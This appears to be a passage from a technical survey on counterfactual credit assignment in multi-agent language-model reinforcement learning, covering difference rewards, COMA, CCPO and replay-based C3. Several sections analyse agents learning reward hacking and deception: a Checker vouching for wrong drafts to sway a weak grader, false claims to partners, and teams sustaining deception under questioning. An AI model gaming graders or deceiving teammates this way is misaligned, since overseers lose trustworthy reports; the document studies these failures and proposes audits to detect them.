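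A test for manipulation of the partner needs an exact grader that can't be fooled and a Drafter with information that the Checker can't see. Researchers would count the Drafter's false claims about that information before and after training, once with a reliable Checker and once with one that spoils good drafts. The shared reward should encourage false claims only with the second Checker. The count before training matters because teams can deceive without this training. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents kept up a deception under questioning in 62% of runs, compared with 31% for single agents.

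## Comparing the result with what would have happened otherwise

When the Checker approves a correct draft, the team earns 1, but it would have earned 1 without a Checker. *Counterfactual credit* accounts for this by giving an agent what the team earned minus what it would have earned had the agent acted differently. The methods differ mainly in which alternative they compare against and how they estimate what the team would have earned under it.

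### Difference rewards

The basic formula comes from research at NASA on large groups of simple learning programs. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001), $z$ stands for the moves of all the agents, $z_{-i}$ for the moves of everyone except agent $i$, and $G$ for the team's reward. Agent $i$'s *difference reward* is

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c_i),$$

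where $c_i$ is a fixed default move. Wolpert and Tumer call it the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film, because the default is often to do nothing, as if the agent had never existed.

Wolpert and Tumer judge a credit by two criteria. It should be *factored*, meaning that with the teammates' moves held fixed, it ranks an agent's possible moves in the same order as the team's reward does. It should also have low *opacity*, meaning that it changes little with the teammates' moves compared with how much it changes with the agent's own. The difference reward is factored whatever the default, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ actually did. A shared reward is factored too, but its opacity rises as the team grows. Wolpert and Tumer compare a shared reward to stock options, which give all employees a reason to help the company, although employees of a large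 company can hardly see the effect of their own work on the share price.

The Checker's natural default is to agree without checking, which would have left the draft unchanged. The trainer therefore only has to grade the draft and the final answer, then subtract the draft's score from the final answer's.

A fixed default can be a poor comparison if the agent rarely makes that move. Wolpert and Tumer therefore also define the *aristocrat utility*, which compares the result with the average over the agent's own possible moves:

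$$AU_i(z) = G(z) - \sum_{a} \pi_i(a)\, G(z_{-i}, a).$$

Under approximations that they consider usually harmless, this has the lowest expected opacity of any credit that subtracts something independent of the agent's own move. A Checker that checks half the time can expect a reward of 1 after a right draft. After a wrong one it can expect 0.25, because a check succeeds half the time and agreement never does. The four runs from the first section then look like this:

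| Run | Draft | Checker | GRPO advantage | Difference reward | Aristocrat utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | agrees | +0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | agrees | +0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | checks and repairs it | +0.58 | +1 | +0.75 |
| 4 | wrong | checks and misses the error | −1.73 | 0 | −0.25 |

Under the shared reward, this group pushed the Checker towards agreeing. Both counterfactual credits push it towards checking.

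Averaged over many runs, a check still scores 0.2 more than an agreement, as it does under the shared reward. But telling that gap apart from chance takes about 40 runs of each kind with the shared reward, 16 with the difference reward and 13 with the aristocrat utility.

The benefit can be much greater in large teams. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, by Tumer and Wolpert, each agent decides whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, and the team tries to choose a set whose errors cancel out. With 100 agents, those trained on the shared reward had trouble learning anything, while those trained on the aristocrat utility did best. With 1,000 agents, the aristocrat utility beat a simple greedy search by up to a factor of twenty.

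The average in the aristocrat utility depends on the agent's current policy, so the credit changes as the agent learns from it. For this reason, Wolpert and Tumer often preferred a fixed default, ideally one close to the agent's average move.

### COMA's learned critic

A trainer can rarely rerun the world to see what a different move would have brought. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, use a *critic* instead, a network that learns to predict the team's future reward $Q(s, u)$ from the state of the game $s$ and everybody's actions $u$. Their method, COMA, gives agent $i$ the advantage

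$$A_i(s,u) = Q(s,u) - \sum_{u'_i} \pi_i(u'_i \mid \tau_i)\, Q\big(s,(u_{-i},u'_i)\big),$$

where $\tau_i$ is what the agent has seen and done so far. This is the aristocrat utility with predicted rewards in place of real ones. The dependence on the agent's habits does no harm here, because the subtracted average contributes nothing to the expected gradient, whatever the current habits are.

The critic takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs one value for each action that agent $i$ could have taken, so a single pass through the network gives every term of the sum. The critic is used only during training, and its input also covers the whole game, although each agent observes only its own surroundings.

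Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on four small StarCraft battles in which each agent controls one unit. It won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of games. A version that kept a central critic but used an ordinary baseline, the expected reward given only the state, won 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%. The first gap is within the margin of error, but the four gaps together suggest that filtering out the effect of teammates' actions helped. COMA was influential, but newer methods have since overtaken it, according to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

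A StarCraft unit chooses from a short list of actions: move in some direction, attack a particular enemy, stop or do nothing. A 200-token message from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of $10^{1000}$ possible messages, which is too many for a network to have an output for each or for a computer to add up. Treating each token as a separate action would make the sum possible, but it would measure the effect of changing one token while the rest of the message stayed the same, which is little help in judging whether the Checker should have checked.

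Foerster and colleagues suggest estimating the sum from samples when actions are continuous, and a trainer could sample alternative messages in the same way. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead trains a second network to predict the average from everything except the agent's own action.

Another complication in dialogue is that later turns respond to earlier ones. StarCraft units act at the same moment, so changing one unit's action leaves the others' actions as they were. But if the Drafter had written something else, the Checker would have replied to that instead. It makes no sense to keep the Checker's reply "I fixed the sign error in line 3" while swapping in a draft without a sign error.

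For agents that take turns, Deshmukh and colleagues therefore hold only the earlier messages fixed and let the later ones respond. If $h$ is the dialogue before the turn and $a$ the message, the ideal credit is

$$A(h,a) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid h, a] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid h].$$

The baseline is the reward the team can expect just before the agent takes its turn. For the Drafter, who speaks first, it is the 0.7 that ordinary training already uses. For the Checker, it is 1 after a right draft and 0.25 after a wrong one. The hard part is estimating this expected reward in the middle of a dialogue.

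### A Thinker and a Solver

Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization (CCPO), by Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, avoids that estimate by removing one agent. A Thinker writes out some reasoning about a maths problem, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. For each problem, the trainer samples four runs of the pair and four answers that the Solver writes without seeing the Thinker's reasoning. The Thinker's raw credit in run $j$ is

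$$\Delta^{(j)} = R_{\text{joint}}^{(j)} - R_{\text{solo}}^{(j)}.$$

If the pair succeeds where the Solver alone failed, the Thinker gets +1. If both succeed or both fail, it gets 0, and if only the Solver alone succeeds, −1. (Removing an agent can distort the comparison, which is one reason for the replay methods in the next section, such as C3.)

The Solver's result can't be compared with what would have happened without it, because there would be no answer. Its reward is a weighted mix of the pair's score and the solo score, with more weight on the pair's score when the Thinker has recently been useful. CCPO also rescales the Thinker's credit by its running average and spread, bounds it with a tanh function, and applies the usual GRPO normalization.

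Li and colleagues prove that, if the solo result doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote in the current run, subtracting it leaves the Thinker's expected gradient unchanged. The condition holds, because the trainer samples the solo answers separately. The theorem also says when the subtraction reduces noise. For an update direction $g$, the baseline that minimizes the variance is

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g\rVert^2 R\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g\rVert^2\big]},$$

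an average of the reward that gives more weight to runs with large updates. The solo result helps if it is closer to $b^*$ than zero is, in a weighted mean-square sense.

However, GRPO already subtracts the group's average reward, which usually comes close to $b^*$, so the solo result should be compared with that average rather than with a baseline of zero. Suppose the pair solves a problem 80% of the time and the Solver alone solves it 60% of the time. If all update directions are equally large, the noise is proportional to the average squared weight on an update. That weight is 0.80 with no baseline. Subtracting the solo result lowers it to 0.44, consistent with the theorem, but subtracting the group average lowers it to about 0.16.

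CCPO also subtracts a group average, but this doesn't remove the extra noise, because the solo result is sampled separately in each run. The average squared weight becomes 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, so the Thinker needs about two and a half times as many runs to learn the same thing as it would under the shared reward. Averaging the four solo results for each problem would remove the noise, but it would also remove the effect of the comparison, because GRPO's centring cancels any number subtracted from every run in a group.

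The noise also affects CCPO's credits for individual runs. If the pair and the Solver alone each succeed 80% of the time, the Thinker contributes nothing on average, but it still gets +1 in 16% of runs and −1 in another 16%.

### Uneven results

Li and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and tested on MATH500 and several other sets. These are the accuracies with a shared reward and then with CCPO, both trained with GRPO:

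| Model | MATH500 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 → 61.0 | 20.0 → 35.0 | 43.9 → 41.6 | 13.6 → 14.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 → 53.4 | 25.0 → 35.0 | 38.7 → 39.5 | 16.5 → 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 → 77.6 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 24.6 → 26.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 → 79.4 | 42.5 → 52.5 | 58.7 → 57.4 | 26.8 → 27.9 |

The large swings on AMC23 are weak evidence because the benchmark has only 40 problems. Qwen2.5-7B's fall from 57.5 to 45.0 is five fewer correct answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that the same model's score on AMC23 can vary by up to 13 points between random seeds, and Li and colleagues report single runs. The gains of 10 and 15 points are uncertain for the same reasons. Qwen2.5-7B's rise on MATH500 is 11 problems out of 500, which is also within chance for a single comparison. The improvement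 of all four models on both MATH500 and MinervaMath is better evidence.

With GSPO, a relative of GRPO that works on whole responses instead of single tokens, CCPO's lead over the shared reward nearly vanishes. Over three teams and five tests, CCPO scored higher seven times, lower five times and the same three times. On MATH500, for example, OLMo-3-7B scored 87.0 with the shared reward and 84.4 with CCPO. The paper's other method, SEPO, sometimes did better than both (a later section covers credit from judges).

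Compute was also unequal, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. CCPO generates twelve messages per problem, while training with the shared reward generates eight. If all messages are about equally long, the shared-reward team could have sampled six runs per problem instead of four with the same compute as CCPO.

It isn't clear that the Thinker's credit produced the gains. When the researchers removed the Thinker after training, the Qwen2.5-7B Solver alone scored 76.0, slightly above the shared-reward pair's 75.4. The Llama-3.1-8B Solver scored 52.0, against 51.8 for its shared-reward pair. For these two models, a stronger Solver could account for much of the improvement. Removing the Thinker from the shared-reward teams as well would have helped settle this. The Thinker did add between 1.4 and 4.6 points in all three models tested.

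### What such credit leaves unchanged

Pure counterfactual credit makes training less noisy, but training still favours whatever behaviour the reward favours. This is because the credit is the reward minus a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own message, and subtracting such a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged. If the reward favours free-riding, then, pure counterfactual credit won't correct it. This limits the claim, often made, that counterfactual credit cures free-riding. Li and colleagues, for example, write that it "explicitly discourages free-riding".

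This can help with laziness that comes from misattribution, because a few unlucky groups like the one in the table will cause the Checker to drift less towards agreeing. The credit can also offset the bias from dividing by the number of turns, which led the Checker to accept sound-looking drafts unchecked. If the Checker checks half the time, the right baseline for such a draft is 0.925, halfway between the success rates of 90% with agreement and 95% with a check. Agreement then gets −0.025 and a check gets +0.025, and dividing these by the number of turns doesn't change their signs.

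This comparison does not remove laziness that the reward favours, as with the unskilled Checker. A credit of zero also does not push an idle agent to work. A Thinker whose notes never affect the result has an expected gradient of zero, as it does under the shared reward, and either way it improves only if it happens to write something useful. An agent can also receive zero credit for good work that a teammate would have done anyway, a problem covered in the later section on dividing the reward.

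Suppose the Checker can vouch for a draft instead of checking it, and the grader accepts three quarters of the wrong answers the Checker vouches for. After a wrong draft, vouching earns an average reward of 0.75 and checking earns 0.5. If the Checker does each half the time, the baseline is 0.625, so vouching gets a credit of +0.125 and checking gets −0.125. After a right draft, both get 0. Averaged over all drafts, vouching is still ahead by 0.1, the same as under the shared reward. Detecting that difference now takes about 73 runs of each kind instead of 100, so better credit assignment teaches the Checker to mislead the grader sooner.

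The same applies to the negotiator that earns more by giving in. A factored credit moves in the same direction as the reward, so it is trustworthy when the reward is right but also reproduces any mistakes in the reward.

### Credits that are more than a baseline

The argument applies to errors in the baseline, but not to errors in the value the baseline is subtracted from. In CCPO, a bad estimate of what the Solver would have done alone makes the Thinker's gradient noisier but doesn't bias it, because the estimate is subtracted from the real reward. In COMA, both values come from the critic, so if the critic scores confident messages too highly, training will favour them even when they don't raise the reward.

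A baseline must also be independent of the message it helps to score. Anything the partner writes afterwards can depend on that message, so using the partner's reply to estimate the Drafter's baseline may bias the update.

CCPO's tanh squashing also does more than subtract a baseline, but with a pass-or-fail grader it cannot reverse a preference on a given problem, because a success by the pair still scores higher than a failure for any solo result. It could do so with graded scores. Suppose one way of writing notes always gives a rescaled credit of 1, and another gives 3 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second is better on average, 1.5 against 1, but after the tanh the first averages 0.76 and the second 0.50.

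The Solver's mixed reward is harder to interpret. If the trainer applies it only to answers written with the Thinker's notes, the solo score comes from a separate answer and again only adds noise. If the trainer also applies it to the solo answers, the Solver is also trained to work alone, which would fit its scores after the Thinker is removed.

*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored "Private" Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a Stanford course project by Park, found less gaming of a weak grader with counterfactual credit than with a shared reward. The average excess reward was 0.03 with counterfactual credit and 0.25 with the shared reward. However, the project multiplied the advantage by the credit, so the argument about baselines doesn't apply to it.

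### Normalization and clipping

As the first section explained, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how much weight each task gets. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that, for pass-or-fail rewards, training still does gradient ascent on an increasing function of the probability of success. So normalization won't make a Checker less likely to vouch on a task where vouching raises its expected reward.

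Graded scores are less safe because, in a group of two runs with different scores, the better run always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference. The negotiator that holds out scores 5 in 80% of runs and 0 in the rest, so about 80% of the time it beats one that gives in for 4.5, even though it earns less on average. Training in pairs would then favour holding out. Larger groups move the result back towards the average, but in small groups the claim that baselines don't change which behaviour the reward favours can fail. In this example the failure discourages capitulation, but with other numbers it would encourage it.

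Clipping, the usual cap on updates, stops reinforcing a token once it is about 20% more likely than when the trainer sampled it, and a similar limit applies to making a token less likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains why the upper limit may affect likely and unlikely tokens differently: a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise by 0.1 before it reaches the cap, but one at 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates the effect of clipping by using random rewards, which favour no particular output. The upper limit alone makes the model's output less varied, and the lower limit makes it more varied.

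A baseline can slightly affect the direction of training because it determines which messages get positive credit, and so which clipping limit applies. If a model already agrees most of the time, the upper limit could favour agreement a little more. Clipping matters only when the trainer reuses the same runs for several updates, because no probability has changed yet at the first update after sampling.

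### Training that stops early

The expected gradient is an average over many possible updates, but a team's training follows only one path. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) shows that two baselines with the same expected gradient and the same variance can lead to different final policies. In one example, the better of two actions earns 1, the worse earns 0, and the baseline is −1. Both actions then have positive credit, so the agent reinforces whichever it chooses. Between 5% and 22% of runs got stuck on the worse action, depending on the step size.

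Less noise isn't always safer, either. Chung and colleagues give a three-action example where the baseline with the least variance can leave the agent stuck on the second-best action, while a noisier one always leads it to the best. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that subtracting the expected reward lets the agent reach the best action by making the updates less aggressive, not by reducing their variance. Both results concern *natural policy gradient*, which takes very large steps for rare actions, so they are only a warning for language model training. Still, they mean that a baseline can do more than save compute. A Checker that gets no credit for agreeing with correct drafts is less likely to commit to agreeing before it has learned to check.

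None of this reduces the reward for vouching, so a training method that reliably finds the highest-reward action will still learn to vouch. A less reliable method might settle on honest checking by luck, but developers shouldn't count on that.

Drift can also produce behaviour that the reward never favoured. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took a partly trained OLMo-2 model and trained it further with rewards decided by coin toss. They also replaced the maths questions with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a maths problem. Accuracy on real arithmetic problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. Mao and colleagues conclude that random updates can bring out abilities the model already has, but researchers disagree about the cause, including whether clipping plays a part.

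The same kind of drift could lead to a habit of agreeing or vouching. Counterfactual credit might then reduce the habit, because it reduces the noise that causes the drift. As with capitulation, repeated training runs would help to distinguish a habit caused by drift from one that the reward reinforces.

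## Replaying the dialogue from a single message

The ideal credit for a message is the team's expected reward just after it minus the expected reward just before it. COMA has a network predict both numbers. In a dialogue, a trainer can instead measure them by having the agents continue several times from the saved text at each point. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) did this for a single model solving maths problems, restarting its solutions between reasoning steps and crediting each step with the change in the success rate.

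*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to teams with a method called C3, short for credit assignment by counterfactual continuation. Of the 84 works Zhang collected for the survey of agent teams, only C3 explicitly estimated counterfactual credit for each message.

### How C3 works

The trainer saves a complete dialogue, picks a turn, and restores the dialogue to the point just before it. The agent whose turn it is writes $n$ alternative messages, all sampled from the current model. The team then finishes each version one or more times, and the grader scores every ending. If message $j$ gets $c_j$ continuations with rewards $R_{j,1}, \dots, R_{j,c_j}$, its average reward is

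$$\hat Q_j = \frac{1}{c_j}\sum_{m=1}^{c_j} R_{j,m}.$$

The baseline is the average reward of the other messages, weighted by their numbers of continuations:

$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{\sum_{k\neq j} c_k \hat Q_k}{\sum_{k\neq j} c_k}.$$

This is an unbiased estimate of the ideal credit. On average, $\hat Q_j$ equals the expected reward after message $j$. The other messages are independent samples from the same model, so on average their mean reward equals the team's expected reward before the turn. Including message $j$ in its own baseline would shrink the difference, so C3 leaves it out. C3 then uses the messages and their advantages in an ordinary PPO update.

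C3 resembles GRPO with a better-matched group, because the messages it compares follow exactly the same dialogue instead of merely sharing a question.

For example, the Checker might write four alternative replies to the wrong draft from run 4 of the first section's table. Two are checks, one of which repairs the error, and two are agreements. The Checker speaks last, so the replies can go straight to the grader, which returns 1 for the successful check and 0 for the others. The successful check gets an advantage of 1 − 0 = +1, and each of the other replies gets 0 − 1/3 = −0.33. The advantages sum to +0.67 for the two checks and −0.67 for the two agreements.

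Over many such groups, checking a wrong draft earns 0.5 on average and agreeing earns 0. If the Checker checks half the time, the average baseline is 0.25, so the average advantages are +0.25 for checking and −0.25 for agreeing. After a right draft, every reply earns 1 and every advantage is 0. Since 40% of drafts are wrong, the averages over all drafts are +0.1 and −0.1, as under the shared reward. But the Drafter no longer adds noise, because all the replies in a group answer the same draft. The averages also match the aristocrat utility, but the trainer doesn't need to know the 0.25 baseline because C3 estimates it from the other replies.

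The Drafter's messages do need continuations, because the Checker still has to reply. Their average advantage is +0.3 when the draft is right and −0.45 when it is wrong.

### How many continuations a message needs

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the reward once the message is fixed, and suppose it is the same for all the alternatives. If each of $n$ messages gets $c$ continuations, the variance of one advantage estimate is

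$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat A_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{c} + \frac{\sigma^2}{(n-1)c} = \frac{\sigma^2 n}{c(n-1)}.$$

The first term comes from the message's own continuations and the second from its baseline. With four messages and four continuations each, the variance is $4\sigma^2/12$, or one third of the return variance. Dividing the same 16 continuations between two messages would give the lowest variance, one quarter of the return variance, but only one comparison. Dividing them among eight messages would raise the variance to 0.57 of the return variance.

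The law covers only the noise from what happens after the sampled messages. Sampling the messages adds more noise. In the group above, the checks averaged +0.33 instead of +0.25 because only one of the other three replies was a check.

The formula has no term for the number of agents, and Chen and colleagues measured noise between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted value in dialogues of two to ten turns. But steady noise doesn't help if the differences between messages shrink. To test this, they gave four alternative opening messages four continuations each, split the continuations into halves, and compared how the two halves ranked the messages:

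| Team | Turns | Variance of the messages' true values | Noise variance with 4 continuations | Rank correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 2 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Three agents | 3 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 4 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Five agents | 5 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
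| Ten agents | 10 | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

If $S$ is the variance of the true values and $N$ the noise variance, the expected correlation is about $S/(S+2N)$, since each half has only two continuations and therefore twice the noise variance. By the same formula, the ten-agent team would need more than a hundred continuations per message to reach the 0.64 that the two-agent team reached with two. That team's opening agent only restates the problem, and nine others still have to work on the answer, so the choice of opening message hardly matters. The table doesn't show that later messages in long dialogues are as hard to assign credit to. Dialogue length isn't the only factor, because two agents with two turns each did better than three agents with one turn each.

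Ranking turns was also difficult in long household tasks in a text simulator. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) estimated the credit of 172 turns twice, using 16 continuations for the original action and for each of four alternatives. The two sets of credits had an ordinary correlation of 0.74 but a rank correlation of 0.33. The data could rule out a credit of zero for only three turns. Rankings within a single run agreed better, with a median correlation of 0.60 where both sets gave a ranking. A trainer can therefore trust a large replayed credit more than the order of many small ones.

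### Compared with a learned critic

Chen and colleagues also used replay to test how well a critic can predict credit. In their two-agent team, a Reasoner writes a plan for a maths problem and an Actor uses the plan to solve it. Both are copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. For each of 100 problems set aside for testing, the researchers took four alternative plans and measured the value of each with 16 fresh continuations.

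C3 ranked the plans using four separate continuations of each, and its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.69 with this reference. A second set of 16 continuations reached only 0.73, so four were nearly as good as 16. A critic that predicted the reward from the problem and the plan reached 0.29.

The critic was a small text encoder trained on plans for 400 problems, and it ranked new plans without using any continuations of them. Training it on two or four times as much data did not close the gap. A larger critic might do better, so the result is stronger evidence against this small critic than against critics in general. But a critic that predicts only the expected reward before a message, as PPO's usually does, cannot rank the four plans because it gives them all the same value. Kazemnejad and colleagues had already found that PPO's critics barely beat chance at ranking alternative reasoning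 steps.

### What the record must contain

Replay gives the right answer only if the saved record holds everything that affects what follows. Formally, for every message $a$ that the trainer might insert,

$$P(\text{later turns}, R \mid a, \text{record}) = P(\text{later turns}, R \mid a, \text{full state}).$$

Chen and colleagues sort systems into three cases: recorded, resampled and hidden state. Their own teams fall into the recorded case because each prompt contains only the problem, earlier messages and fixed instructions. A coding agent needs a fuller record because it also edits files and installs software. In *SPROUT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) save the whole file system and the conversation after every turn. Restoring only the conversation and the working folder would miss packages installed elsewhere. They also forbid background processes so that nothing important is left in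 memory. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that can also save and restore running processes in milliseconds.

In a *resampled* system, some part is random, and the trainer draws it again from the same distribution. For example, *CollabLLM* (2025) estimates the value of a model's reply by simulating several continuations of the conversation. Resampling adds noise but no bias if the simulated partner behaves like the real one.

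Everything else is *hidden state*. Suppose an agent books the last seat on a real flight. Restoring the conversation won't make the seat available again, so the alternative messages are tried under different conditions from the original. C3 offers no guarantee in such cases, and Chen and colleagues advise treating a system as hidden state unless someone can show that it belongs to one of the other cases.

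The trainer also can't save effort by reusing the rest of the old dialogue after a new message. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) switched coding agents to a different model partway through a task. After early switches, only 3% to 8% of the remaining states in the old log were still valid. But rerunning the logged commands in a fresh container reproduced the starting point for a replay in 707 of 708 cases.

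Even feeding back plain text doesn't restore a model's internal numbers exactly, because rounding varies slightly with how the server groups its work. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured the effect on credit for single tokens. Feeding the text back in changed whether a credit was positive, negative or zero 14 to 28 percentage points more often than repeating the measurement from the model's saved internal state. The errors averaged about zero, and they disappeared with software whose results don't depend on how the server groups requests. They are probably a minor source of noise when credit is assigned to whole messages and averaged over several continuations.

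### Why deleting an agent gives a different answer

C3 replaces one message with others that the agent could have written. CCPO removes the agent's message altogether, which leaves the next agent reading something it would never normally see. Chen and colleagues show how large this shift is. If later agents read the message word for word, the distributions of what they read with and without the agent differ by at least

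$$1 - \pi(\text{empty message} \mid h)$$

in total variation, a distance that runs from 0 to 1. For an agent that never sends an empty message, the distance is therefore 1.

Suppose the Checker gets no draft and answers correctly 30% of the time on its own. Measured against that baseline, a right draft gets a credit of 1 − 0.3 = +0.7 and a wrong one gets 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05, whereas replay gives +0.3 and −0.45. Using the no-draft baseline therefore adds 0.4 to both credits. The expected update is still correct because this offset doesn't depend on what the Drafter wrote. But any single wrong draft gets almost no penalty, and a developer comparing the two agents' credits would overrate the Drafter's messages. More runs would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't remove the offset.

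Chen and colleagues looked for this offset at 150 turns of a three-agent team. At the 52 turns where the choice of message appeared to matter most, removing the agent moved the credit up or down by 0.20 on average, but the net shift was only +0.02. Some of the 0.20 must be sampling noise, because the estimate with the agent present used just 16 continuations per turn.

### Training with replayed credit

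Chen and colleagues trained the Reasoner and Actor with C3, MAGRPO and MAPPO. Liu, Liang and colleagues developed MAGRPO, the shared-reward version of GRPO mentioned earlier, in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). MAPPO, studied in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021), is PPO with a central critic. In this comparison, the critic read all the agents' inputs.

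Each method could grade eight endings per problem. The other two methods produced them with eight separate runs, while C3 sampled two plans and had the Actor write four solutions to each. The trainer compares the solutions within each group of four, and compares the plans by the average score of their solutions. These are the accuracies with two different limits on the length of a message:

| Training | MATH500, 512 tokens | MATH500, 2,048 tokens | AMC23, 2,048 tokens | Training tokens with the 2,048 limit |
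|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 88.5 | 75.8 | – |
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 88.9 | 78.3 | 192 million |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 89.0 | 76.9 | 214 million |
| C3 | 82.8 | 89.5 | 81.1 | 120 million |

With the 512-token limit, C3 beat MAGRPO by 8.28 points on MATH500 (95% interval 7.48 to 9.08, five training runs per method). However, the untrained team scored higher with 2,048 tokens than any trained team did with 512, so much of C3's lead may come from learning to finish within the limit. With the longer limit, the lead shrinks to half a point over a MAGRPO model saved before its training collapsed. C3's lead on AMC23 is larger, but that test is small and each method was trained only once in this setting.

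The comparison with MAPPO also doesn't isolate the effect of credit assignment, because MAPPO divided each message's advantage by its length and C3 did not. Dividing by length weakens the penalty for long failures, which matters most when the limit is tight.

C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO in the 2,048-token setting because its tree requires fewer messages. Two plans and eight solutions make 10 messages, while eight separate runs of two messages make 16.

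### Cost and reach

The saving disappears in long dialogues if the trainer replays every turn. With four alternatives and four continuations at each of $K$ turns, it has to generate

$$4K + 8K(K-1)$$

messages, assuming that turns do not share continuations. That is 24 messages for a two-turn dialogue, 760 for ten turns and 32,512 for 64 turns. Eight ordinary runs would need 16, 80 and 512. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) gives this growing cost as a drawback of VinePPO and works on better critics instead. COSAC, covered in the next section, estimates each agent's credit without extra runs.

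Replaying only some turns saves compute, and so does reducing the luck in each comparison. Suppose two wrong drafts are equally good, so that each leads to success 25% of the time. If the trainer continues them independently, they end differently in 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of pairs, and the trainer wrongly favors one draft. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) reuses the random numbers that selected the later tokens. Similar situations then tend to produce the same replies, and most such pairs tie.

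In their experiments with a single search agent, this cut the share of credits with the wrong sign from 21.7% to 6.9%. They also favoured turns where a replay took little compute and was likely to change the outcome, and corrected for this selection to keep the credits unbiased. Training generated 1.7 times as many tokens as GRPO, compared with 3.2 times for VinePPO. But the search tool always returned the same results for the same query. Shared luck would help less with an unpredictable tool or a partner that reacts strongly to small changes.

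A conversation with a real person can't be replayed from an earlier message, so a trainer has to use simulated users instead. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change their approach instead of objecting. Replaying a dialogue with such a simulator would give too much credit to claims that a real customer would have challenged. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

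Even exact credit holds only for the partners' current behaviour. A check, for example, contributes less once the Drafter has improved. C3 therefore runs new continuations after each round of updates. C3 is also limited to comparing messages the agent currently writes. If ReMA's reasoner returned only blank messages, every alternative would be blank too, and replay would provide no training signal towards writing useful ones.

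### Replaying a concession or a false claim

In the section on capitulation, a Checker raised a correct objection and withdrew it after the Drafter had fixed the answer, and the shared reward reinforced both messages. Replaying the dialogue from the withdrawal shows that the team would also have earned 1 if the Checker had kept its objection, so the withdrawal gets no credit. The objection gets positive credit because replaying from that point shows that the team would have done worse without it. The Checker is therefore no longer rewarded for giving in, but it isn't penalized either, because withdrawing the objection did not affect the score.

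The result differs for the negotiator that earns more by conceding (4.41 on average, against 4.0 for holding out). If it concedes half the time and holds out half the time, replay gives conceding a credit of about +0.2 and holding out about −0.2. A developer who sees concessions earn positive credit at this turn knows that the scoring of failed negotiations needs attention.

To assign credit to a false claim made to a partner, such as "I confirmed this in two sources", the trainer can replay the same draft with and without the claim. The claim gets negative credit if it stops a competent Checker from checking, and positive credit if it stops an unskilled one. Replay measures how the claim affects the reward, regardless of whether the claim is true.

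*Wrong but Useful* (Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) shows that a message with a wrong answer can still help its reader. In one engineering problem, a model read five proposed solutions, all with wrong final answers. One of them contained a formula that gave the right result, although its stated answer was a different number. The reader solved the problem in 13 of 40 attempts with all five messages and in none of 20 without that one. Removing a different wrong message raised its success to 19 of 20. The researchers picked this example afterwards, but in a planned retest of 73 wrong messages that had seemed helpful, 34 again improved the reader's chances. Training models to write honest messages therefore requires checking the claims in those messages.

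Manipulating the grader is easier to detect, because the trainer can grade the same continuations twice, once with the usual grader and once with an exact answer checker. In the earlier example, the swayed grader gives a credit of +0.125 for vouching for a wrong draft and −0.125 for checking it. The exact checker would change these credits to −0.25 and +0.25. A message whose credit changes from positive to negative was rewarded for swaying the grader. The comparison requires questions with known answers, but only for an occasional audit. If no credits change sign in the audit, the trainer can keep using the cheaper grader for the rest of the training data.

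## Dividing the team's reward among its members

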